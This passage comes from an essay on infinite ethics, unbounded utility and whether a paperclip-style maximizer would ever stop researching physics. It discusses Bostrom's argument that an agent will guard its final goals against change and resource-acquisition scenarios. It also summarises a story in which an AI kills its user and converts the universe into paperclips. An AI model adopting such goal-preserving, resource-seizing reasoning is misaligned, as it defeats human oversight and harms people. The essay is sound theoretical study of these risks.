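and to use finite goods only to break ties. Carlsmith discusses a rule of this kind and notes that Bostrom considered a similar one. It does restore some order. With the invented figures and no risk of infinite harm, protecting civilization comes first, ahead of child universes by a factor of a million. Shulman's argument works again, with probabilities in place of expected values. Telescopes matter again too, since a measurement that makes endless computing less likely lowers the score of research into it. Wilkinson's donor can ask whether $2,000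 does more for the chance of endless life as bednets or as positronium research, and the answer could easily be bednets.

Ties almost never happen, however, so the rule almost never takes finite goods into account and does nothing to reduce the fanaticism problem. An agent following it would let a famine continue if stopping it lowered the chance of an infinite good by 10⁻⁴⁰.

The rule also can't usefully rank worlds with infinite amounts of both happiness and suffering. Carlsmith describes one in which infinitely many people live in bliss forever, but each once gets a speck of dust in the eye. In another, infinitely many people are tortured forever, but each once gets to lick a lollipop. Both contain infinite pleasure and infinite pain, so the rule either treats them as equally good or can't compare them. This is a practical problem for anyone hoping to make universes, because a child universe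 that inflated forever and produced every possible history would also contain infinite amounts of both.

The world may also already contain infinite good. *Infinities In Ethics* gives the example of saving the whales, which makes no difference to their number if there are infinitely many either way. Bostrom called this problem "infinitarian paralysis" and discussed three kinds of remedy. We could change which goods count (for instance, by discounting distant ones), how we add them up, or how we use the totals to make choices (for instance, by ignoring very small probabilities). Carlsmith thinks paralysis by itself is manageable, because an agent can consider how much good it adds and ignore the total.

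That works when the agent adds something finite, but when it adds something infinite, we need to know whether one infinite good can be bigger than another. Suppose two worlds contain the same endless line of people, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In world A every fourth person has a good life, starting with person 1, and in world B every second person does. Everyone else has a life worth nothing.

World B seems better than World A because it improves infinitely many lives and makes none worse. But we can also pair the first good life in A with the first in B, the second with the second, and so on forever, and do the same with the empty lives. Every life then has an equally good partner, so the two worlds are equally good if it doesn't matter who has which life. We therefore have to reject either that principle or the principle that improving some lives without making any worse makes a world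 better.

Carlsmith reports that most people give up the second. The usual replacement compares worlds by the value inside a sphere that grows at the same rate in all directions. World B ranks higher on this measure because good lives are twice as dense there. Carlsmith tentatively prefers this approach to its rivals, but it has a strange consequence. In a universe with infinitely many happy planets, pulling them all an inch closer together would justify adding any finite number of miserable ones, even though nobody on the happy planets would notice the change.

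The method also requires the two worlds to have locations that we can match up. A child universe has its own space, with no natural match to ours or to that of another child universe. The method therefore helps least with creating child universes, the project that physicists have studied most.

### A game with only finite prizes

An agent that declares infinite outcomes impossible would still face similar trouble from the St Petersburg game, in which every prize is finite.

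The prize in that game starts at 2 units and doubles with each tails, so half of all players get 2 units, and three quarters get no more than 4. Only 1 in 512 gets more than a thousand, and 1 in 524,288 gets more than a million. But the expected prize is infinite, because each possible length of the game adds 1 unit to it and the game has no maximum length.

Suppose the prizes are years of happy life and the casino has to obey known physics, which on Ord's figures allows about 10⁹² years of human experience. The casino can award the full prize for games of up to 305 flips. If it awards 10⁹² years for any longer game, a ticket is worth only about 306 years. Without this cap, the rest of the ticket's infinite value would come from prizes that known physics forbids.

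Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, show that the unrestricted game has no fair price, because no sure prize is exactly as good as a ticket. If the casino stopped paying after n flips, a ticket would be worth n units. The full game is better than that for every n, so it is worth more than any finite prize. But it is worth less than any infinite prize, because it is certain to pay something finite, and nobody would give up an infinite good for that.

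This leads to bad decisions. Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values each extra dollar as much as the last and holds a ticket that pays in dollars. A stranger will tell her what her ticket pays, then offer her a fresh ticket in exchange for hers and $100.

Lin can predict what she will do at the meeting. Whether she hears $4 or $4 million, the amount will be finite, so she will prefer the fresh ticket and pay $100 for it. But today the two tickets are equally good, so she expects the meeting only to leave her $100 poorer. She will therefore pay $50 to avoid it, which leaves her $50 worse off than if she had gone and kept her ticket.

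A funder whose projects had payoffs like these would pay to avoid seeing their results. Agents that ignore small probabilities can have the same fault, so this fault doesn't favor either side in the argument over Fanaticism.

### A gamble that would have to be better than itself

Christiano (2022), in *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, proved that the conflict goes deeper than expected values. The proof doesn't mention a utility function, and doesn't assume that the agent can compare every pair of gambles. It needs three conditions:

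- **Antisymmetry:** if one gamble is better than another, the second is not also better than the first.
- **Unbounded utilities:** there is an endless sequence of outcomes, each more than twice as good as the one before. That is, a coin flip between the next outcome and some fixed poor outcome is better than having the present one for certain.
- **Dominance:** replacing every prize in a gamble with something better makes the whole gamble better, even if there are infinitely many prizes.

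To see why no agent can satisfy all three, suppose the poor outcome is worth 0 and the others are worth 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on. We start with the gamble in the first two columns and replace each prize with a coin flip worth more than that prize.

| Prize | Chance | Replace it with a coin flip between | Value of the coin flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 and 3 | 1.5 |
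| 3 | 1/8 | 0 and 9 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 1/16 | 0 and 27 | 13.5 |
| … | … | … | … |

Every prize has improved, so by Dominance the new gamble is better. Every coin flip gives 0 half the time, so the chance of 0 is 1/2. A prize of 1 comes up in half of the cases that used to give 0, so its chance is 1/4. The chance of 3 is half of 1/4, or 1/8, and so on down the table. These are the same chances as in the old gamble, so the two gambles are identical, and the gamble would have to be better than itself.

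The result is harsher if outcomes can be unboundedly bad as well, as they can for a totalist who counts suffering. Fanaticism as Russell defines it already covers both directions. Consider a gamble with prizes of +1, −3, +9, −27, +81 and so on, with chances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. We can group its prizes in two ways:

- (1/2 − 3/4) + (9/8 − 27/16) + ⋯, where every group is negative;
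- 1/2 + (−3/4 + 9/8) + (−27/16 + 81/32) + ⋯, where every group is positive.

The gamble can be divided into parts that are all worse than nothing, or into parts that are all better than nothing. An agent that wants any gamble whose parts are all better than nothing, and wants to avoid any gamble whose parts are all worse, must therefore both want this one and want to avoid it. Christiano finds it hard to think of a more basic rule to give up.

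### Impossible agents or broken rules?

The proofs show that no ranking of all possible gambles can satisfy every rule on the list, but they don't rule out an agent with unbounded utility. We could easily program a machine to list some possible outcomes, multiply the number of paperclips in each by its probability, and add up the results. It would break none of the rules as long as its lists were finite, but given a gamble with infinitely many outcomes, it would have to break a rule or fail to give an answer.

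Christiano thinks unbounded utilities are the easiest thing to give up, but concedes that people may not be free to choose how much they care about extreme outcomes. Someone who gives up Dominance instead can say that no infinitely valuable gamble is better than another. This is consistent, but it means not caring about an extra dollar in every possible world, or about doubling the probability of all the good worlds. They also lose their reason to research exotic physics, since they can't rank the research above an apple.

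Several readers preferred to restrict the gambles. An agent might refuse to believe in payoffs whose probabilities don't fall fast enough, as a leverage penalty tries to ensure they do, or might consider only finitely many outcomes. Christiano doubts that the second option makes sense, because parents raising a child who could later face any of infinitely many decisions already face infinitely many outcomes. For someone firmly committed to unbounded utility, Christiano suggests no longer using probabilities to describe uncertainty, though nobody has worked out what would replace them.

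To judge how bad it is to break the rules, Russell and Isaacs focus on the sure-thing principle, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage. It says that if you would prefer B to A whatever the answer to some question turned out to be, you should prefer B now. Savage's version covers questions with finitely many possible answers. Lin breaks the version for infinitely many, because she would prefer a second ticket to her own whatever hers turned out to pay, and her own to the second whatever the second turned out to pay, but she can't prefer each to the other now. Russell and Isaacs argue that the best reasons for the finite version, such as not paying to avoid information, support the infinite one equally well.

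This matters for the research argument because the sure-thing principle is one of the main reasons to maximize expected utility. A fanatic who uses the principle to justify multiplying tiny chances by vast prizes, but drops it when the prizes have no limit, needs to explain why it applies only in the first case.

The infinite version of the principle allows infinite values. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She chooses whichever option gives the better chance of the aquarium, and considers the park only to break ties. Her preferences are consistent. The principle forbids an endless sequence of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last, so it rules out chasing ever greater infinite prizes. But an agent may still value an eternal universe infinitely more than anything finite, as long as its finite values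 have a ceiling and there is some highest kind of infinite good. It would then be fanatical about that one prize, and would act just like the agent that compares the chances of infinite outcomes, including in the famine example.

Russell and Isaacs are not sure the rule is right. They quote three other philosophers' example of Methuselah, who would give up a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the life were long enough. His preferences seem sensible, yet they lead to the same problem as Lin's. "To be honest, we're not sure what to think," they write. Their uncertainty seems reasonable, because unbounded utility breaks a rule supported by strong arguments, but a ceiling on utility also has consequences that are hard to accept.

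In practice an agent can avoid the paradoxes by considering only a finite list of possibilities, as people do, but its plans then depend on where the list stops. Christiano thinks our actual beliefs about the number of happy people already resemble a St Petersburg game. If we take seriously a small chance that resources gathered early allow exponentially more lives later, speed matters most, and we should rush to settle other galaxies. If we add a chance that the universe contains vastly more civilizations than we can see, all in a position like ours, avoiding extinction matters most again. Each new possibility involves so many more lives than the last that it dominates the calculation. An agent that keeps looking for stranger hypotheses will therefore keep changing its mind about what to do, even though each calculation seems conclusive at the time.

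## Whether a fixed-goal maximizer would ever stop doing physics

A fixed-goal maximizer is an agent that pursues one unchanging final goal and values everything else only as a means. The standard example is a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. Unlike a person, who would probably tire of changing plans with every new calculation and settle for one, it would never get tired. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine could be far better at physics than any human and still want only paperclips. It would do physics because better technology makes more paperclips. But every laboratory uses material that could have been paperclips, so at some point the machine has to decide whether it knows enough.

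### One galaxy for research, or all of them

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on superintelligent AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical AI that wants to eat as much cheesecake as possible, with tastier cheesecakes counting for more. It can't work out the best recipe in advance, so it has to experiment. If it controlled a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years using up one of them on research, never making the same cheesecake twice and investigating every technology with the slightest chance of helping. Once further improvements became too small to be worth seeking, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that until the end of time.

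Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a real AI to care only about cheesecake. Their example illustrates the trade-off between exploring, which means trying new options, and exploiting, which means using the best option so far. In a simple version, a machine can pull levers a billion times. Each lever always pays the same amount, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, but the machine has to pull a lever to find out. If its best lever pays m, trying a new one costs about m − ½ on that pull and raises each of the N later payments by (1 − m)²/2 on average. Exploring is therefore worthwhile while

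N × (1 − m)²/2 > m − ½.

With about a billion pulls left, the machine should keep trying new levers until one pays about 0.99997 or more. This takes around 32,000 tries on average, and the machine then pulls that lever for the remaining 99.997% of the time.

The machine can settle on one lever because no lever pays more than 1. Suppose instead that the chance of a lever paying more than x were 1/x, for any x above 1. The expected payment from an untried lever would then be infinite, so the machine would never go back to one it had already tried. Cheesecake can presumably get only so tasty, but for an agent with unbounded utility, there might be no limit to the value of what it could find in physics.

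A far more ambitious plan is to use all the available time and matter to look for a way to survive the end of the universe. This is a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies a religious life. The agent would first need to know exactly how the universe will end, which might take very long observations of dark energy or a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. It could then try to prevent the end, move to another universe, or run computers on the energy of a collapse. It might have to choose this plan early, because self-copying probes would be hard to coordinate once they had set off at nearly the speed of light. Even an escape might not end the research, since the next universe could be finite too.

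Pursuing the goal now and continuing research conflict most sharply if the agent has to choose between them permanently. Suppose a device would fill the whole reachable universe with whatever the agent values, and keep it that way until heat death, but leave nothing for science. An agent with unbounded utility would refuse to switch it on if further research had even a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of multiplying the result by 10³⁰.

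Leaving one galaxy out for research is a compromise that works only for some discoveries. With 20 billion galaxies in reach, the agent gives up almost nothing, and one galaxy has more than enough energy for an enormous research programme. That galaxy would also be enough to make use of a method for creating a child universe, because the starting material may weigh only about 10 kg. But a way to get more out of ordinary matter would come too late for all the galaxies that the device has already used. To prepare for that kind of discovery, the agent has to hold back the galaxies themselves, and it needs to know for how long.

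### When to give up on a hypothesis

A small model shows how such an agent could decide. Suppose the machine is investigating a single hypothesis about new physics, on these terms:

- The hypothesis has a prior probability of one in a million.
- If it is true, each round of research has a 10% chance of finding the new physics.
- Each round uses up 0.1% of the machine's remaining resources, which is about what it would lose by waiting five million years while galaxies drift out of reach.
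- Success multiplies the machine's output by 10¹².

Every failed round makes the hypothesis less likely. After n failures its probability is about 10⁻⁶ × 0.9ⁿ, so another round is worth its cost while

10⁻⁶ × 0.9ⁿ × 0.1 × 10¹² > 0.001.

The left side starts at 100,000 and falls by 10% with each failure. The machine stops after 175 rounds, having spent 16% of its resources. It still gives the hypothesis a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁴, but that is now too low to justify another round.

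| Success multiplies output by | Rounds before the machine gives up | Resources spent |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 44 | 4.3% |
| 10¹² | 175 | 16.1% |
| 10²⁴ | 438 | 35.5% |
| 10¹⁰⁰ | 2,099 | 87.8% |

Making the prize a trillion times larger, from 10¹² to 10²⁴, adds only 263 rounds. In general, if p is the prior probability, q the chance of finding the physics in one round, c the share of resources that a round uses and M the prize, the machine stops after about

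n = ln(pqM/c) / −ln(1 − q)

rounds. The amount of research therefore grows only with the logarithm of the stakes. The same is true of the prior, so an error by a factor of a thousand changes the answer by just 66 rounds. For any finite prize, an agent with unbounded utility eventually gives up on a hypothesis that keeps failing, and it needs no special rule against small probabilities to do so.

Its behaviour is still extreme. The hypothesis has a one in a million chance of being true, and if it is true, the first 44 rounds have a 99% chance of revealing it. With a prize of 10¹², the machine does another 131 rounds, using nearly 12% of its starting resources, in case the first 44 missed it.

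The total is only 16% partly because the search is efficient. If each round had only a 0.1% chance of finding the physics, each failure would be much weaker evidence that the physics doesn't exist, and the machine would continue for 13,809 rounds, leaving it with one millionth of its resources. If each round of the original search instead used only a billionth of the machine's resources, the search would last 306 rounds rather than 175 but use less than a millionth of the total. The cheesecake plan looks sensible because in it, research takes so few resources that one galaxy is enough to try everything.

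### What could keep the search going

The model includes only one hypothesis, but a machine that gives up on one can think of another. Suppose it thinks of more, with prior probabilities of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹⁰, 10⁻¹² and so on. If each offers the same prize of 10¹², the machine investigates the original and the first three new ones, and ignores the rest. It stops after 439 rounds with almost two thirds of its resources left.

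If the prizes grow as fast as the probabilities shrink, to 10¹⁴, 10¹⁶, 10¹⁸ and so on, every hypothesis is worth 175 rounds and the machine always has reason to continue. After 40 hypotheses it has used 99.9% of its resources, although the chance that any of them was true was little more than one in a million. Whether the machine ever stops therefore depends on how fast the prizes grow compared with how fast the probabilities shrink, and no experiment can measure that for physics nobody has thought of yet.

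An infinite prize has the same effect with a single hypothesis. Repeated failures never reduce the hypothesis's probability to zero, so another attempt is always worth the resources it uses. The machine stops only if it succeeds, runs out of usable energy, or finds a proof that the hypothesis is false and is certain the proof is correct.

A maximizer can also keep doing research forever because it has no better use for its resources. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to recount them, check that they met the specifications, and then check the checks. Each test would add much less certainty than the one before, but the AI would keep testing, and acquire more resources to do so, unless some alternative had higher expected utility.

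In this respect, a machine built to make 32 paperclips may be harder to stop than one built to make as many as possible. The maximizer can always turn its laboratories into more paperclips, but the 32-paperclip machine will stop testing only if each test slightly lowers its utility. Suppose it starts with a 1 in 1,000 doubt about its paperclips, and each test removes 90% of the remaining doubt but lowers its utility by 10⁻¹⁵ of the value of success. It stops after 12 tests, but would never stop if testing had no penalty.

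Bostrom also lists reasons why an AI with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. It might never need the technology, the research might take too many resources, or the technology might threaten its internal stability, for instance by making it easier for parts of the AI to rebel. An agent can give up intelligence for similar reasons. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs. A paperclip machine that expected to learn nothing more of use could likewise scrap its laboratories.

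### The wine that always gets better

An agent can also fail by never using what it has learned. The philosopher John Pollock described this problem in 1983 with a puzzle that Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints. A bottle of EverBetter Wine improves forever. Whatever year we choose to drink it, the next year would have been better, yet never drinking it is worst of all.

A machine that compares only "start production now" with "do one more year of research" can fall into the same trap. If a year of research always raises its eventual output by 2%, and a year's delay loses one part in five billion of the reachable universe, the machine will choose research every year. It will never make a paperclip, even though the number it could eventually make keeps growing.

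*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) gives a version in which waiting is painful. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. The man accepts, but as he leaves Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell. He accepts this offer and every later one, so he spends eternity in Hell while the number of days he is owed in Heaven keeps growing. A machine that keeps spending resources on research, always in return for a larger output later, is in the same position.

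The man's mistake, according to Arntzenius and colleagues, is to judge each offer without considering which later offers he will accept. Once he considers them, he finds that no number of days in Hell is best, because one more would always be better. Stopping after a thousand days is still better than stopping after ten, so if he can bind himself to a plan, he should choose some large number. An agent that can't bind itself, and whose present choices have no influence on its later ones, may choose rationally at every step and still end up with nothing.

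A machine that can rewrite its own code might be better than a person at committing to stop research. It could set a date for starting production and make itself unable to change that date. But its goal gives it no reason to prefer that date to a later one, so the choice would be arbitrary. It would also have to commit in advance, because otherwise it would choose another year of research when the date arrived.

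Several other remedies are less reliable than they look:

- **Impatience.** An agent that cares 1% less about each successive year will open a wine whose quality grows in proportion to its age after about 100 years. But if the quality grows by 2% a year, the same agent will wait forever.
- **A ceiling on utility.** If the wine's quality after t years is 1 − 2⁻ᵗ, waiting is still always better. A ceiling does limit the damage, since after ten years the agent has less than 0.1% left to gain and might as well drink.
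- **A random date.** The agent could toss a coin after 2 years, 4 years, 8 years and so on, and drink at the first heads. It is certain to drink eventually, and the expected quality is infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. But half the time it drinks after only two years, and starting the tosses later would be better.

Under known physics, the machine would eventually have reason to stop research and start production, because the resources within its reach shrink over time. Even if research could eventually multiply its output by 10³³, about the gap between humanity's present energy use and all the starlight in reach, growth of 2% a year would achieve this in roughly 3,800 years. After that, delay would only lose galaxies to cosmic expansion. The risk of postponing production forever therefore applies mainly to a machine that takes seriously the chance of endless improvement. If its research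 found a way around heat death, the discovery would remove the deadline that had given it a reason to start production.

A machine that would postpone production forever in an endless universe could pass every ordinary test, because the tasks people give machines nearly always have deadlines or a best possible result. Its designer might therefore not notice the flaw in advance.

Current AI systems may not make decisions this way at all. *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions* (2026) tested 28 language models on the St Petersburg game, which people will usually pay only a small amount to play. It concludes that models can give human-like answers without deciding as humans do, and recommends checking whether a model's choices stay coherent when the structure of the game changes. A model that offers a few dollars for a ticket therefore may not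 have anything like a ceiling on utility. The experiment gives little information about what a much more capable system would do with a real chance of an astronomical payoff.

### Research without curiosity

People often do physics because they enjoy finding things out, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind could be good at physics without this enjoyment. Every capable mind needs to gather useful information, and an agent can do that by estimating the value of information. Such an agent wouldn't necessarily keep exploring once it had no practical reason to.

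One objection is that curiosity is useful in ways nobody can calculate. Someone might dig up an odd-looking patch of ground for no reason and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a machine could learn from such cases that information often proves valuable for reasons that were not obvious beforehand. It could then adopt a policy of investigating every strange noise, and of digging up patches of ground when that took little effort, and improve the policy as results came in. This might work better than human curiosity, which evolved long before science. For most of history people were satisfied with the story that an angry god throws lightning, and students who learn the real explanation are often bored by the mathematics.

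A fixed-goal maximizer would have no reason to make itself curious. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to taking a pill to make yourself love opening car doors. Opening them is useful, but enjoying it for its own sake wouldn't make you better at shopping, and might keep you in the car park opening and closing the door instead. They think even an AI that started out curious might replace the feeling with a calculation. They consider this the most likely outcome but not certain, since training might give an AI some love of exploration for its own sake, as evolution gave humans.

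A machine that values information only for its use in planning stops researching when another experiment would not change its plans enough to justify the resources used. A machine that also values knowledge for its own sake may continue. In the stopping model, if the machine valued the knowledge from each round as much as 0.1% of its remaining resources, that knowledge alone would justify the round, and the machine would never stop. It would keep doing physics even without a tiny chance of a vast prize.

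The reply about buried treasure is convincing for the kinds of surprise that a machine has encountered before, but weaker for exotic physics. A machine can learn from past discoveries how often odd measurements lead to better engines. But nobody has ever found a way past the limits set by known physics, so the machine would have no record of how often strange experiments achieve this and would have to rely on its prior.

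### What a paperclip machine would study

In *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun argues that a world devoted to paperclips might be surprisingly rich. The machines would need enormous amounts of steel, so they would have to invent better ways of mining and refining, build spacecraft, and find the energy to run them. They might wonder whether there was accessible iron beyond the solar system, or whether they could make iron economically from lighter elements. Creative thought might even require play and art. Arun points out that evolution selects only for reproduction, yet it led to science, music and friendship.

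This is a good argument that the machines would do a lot of science at first, but the wording of their goal would limit which science they did. Suppose the goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in existence. A finished paperclip uses no energy, so computing in a colder universe would help little directly. The machine would mainly need matter. On Ord's figures, the 2% of matter that may be usable is enough for a little under 10⁵⁴ one-gram paperclips. Switching from steel to lithium, the lightest metal, would make each paperclip nearly 15 times lighter, and learning to use dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies could provide up to 50 times as much material. These gains are far less exotic than escaping heat death, and the machine should look for them first.

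If the goal is instead to have made as many paperclips as possible over all time, the machine can melt old ones down and make them again. Usable energy then sets the limit, and a way around heat death would be worth far more. A change of wording that seems trivial to a programmer could therefore determine whether the machine had any reason to pursue Dyson's scheme.

In the short story *The Last Paperclip*, a lonely man living on a comet asks an AI for paperclips and forgets to include the line of code that would have made it care about people. The AI persuades him to leave the solar system, kills him, and spends most of the history of the universe fusing hydrogen into lithium and turning the lithium into paperclips. It fights other civilizations along the way, but believes it can never defeat entropy, and does not escape it.

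When all other matter runs out, the AI's probes start turning each other into paperclips. If there is no other reason to choose between two probes, the one that has made more paperclips survives. The last group waits beside a black hole and runs on its Hawking radiation, which supplies enough energy for one paperclip every few eons. Eventually a single probe remains. It waits for a set time in case it has missed a chance to make another paperclip, then takes itself apart while counting.

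The probe never considers whether the laws of physics allow a way out, even though it has almost unlimited time to think. A real maximizer with unbounded utility would have had a strong reason to investigate this long before, while it still had galaxies to use. The story's ending is consistent with such research, because the search could have failed, which has a 99.9999% chance of happening in the stopping model.

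One reader of *The Last Paperclip* suggested that the story's AI might simulate a universe in which it could make paperclips forever. This would satisfy the AI only if simulated paperclips counted. It wants solid metal ones of a reasonable size, and has already rejected plastic.

### Research is not the same as a world full of minds

Arun expects the machines to develop more than science. If they ran different software, the better designs could spread, and selection might produce cooperation, communities, and something that worked like love or hatred. The machines might also drift from their goal, because one that put slightly more energy into copying itself and slightly less into making paperclips would leave more copies. Making paperclips might eventually become a habit that served no purpose. A central controller could suppress these machines, as a body fights cancer, but perhaps not all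 of them.

Part of Arun's picture depends on the machine failing to keep its goal fixed. A civilization that evolved beyond paperclips might be rich in many ways, but it would no longer be a fixed-goal maximizer. Bostrom argues that an agent has good reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still wants to. A paperclip machine would therefore try hard to prevent the evolution that Arun describes.

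A fixed-goal maximizer might well keep its goal as it spreads. A reader of *The Last Paperclip* expected natural selection to take over once the probes began to consume each other, because those that cared most about survival would kill the rest. Another reader answered that evolution needs many generations, copying errors that affect survival, and enough competition between the variants. Digital signatures could let a probe detect nearly every copying error, and vast distances would keep most probes from competing. There might also be few generations. If each settled galaxy sent probes to a thousand new ones, they could settle all 20 billion galaxies in reach within four generations.

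Variety might shrink even without such precautions. Good chess players use many different strategies, but a computer with a complete table of an endgame looks up a best move. Similarly, once the machine had found the best way to make a paperclip, it would use that method everywhere. Rival civilizations could keep it inventive for longer, because adapting opponents create new problems. Without rivals, its factories would need very little intelligence, and even in the story many parts of the AI are much less intelligent than the whole.

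Someone who hopes a universe run by such a machine would contain something of value should therefore consider minds and research separately. One enormous computer with no experiences might do all the research, and a universe full of happy minds might have no physicists. Arun leaves open whether the machines have inner lives, adding "if they had any" when he mentions them. A reader of the story similarly distinguished between a universe that makes a good story and one that is interesting to anybody living in it.

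The research period might also be very short compared with what follows. In the cheesecake example it lasts a million years, while the longest-lived stars will take about 10¹⁴ years to burn out and cool. Even if the AI made discoveries throughout that million years, it would spend more than 99.999999% of the time until those stars cool eating the same cheesecake.
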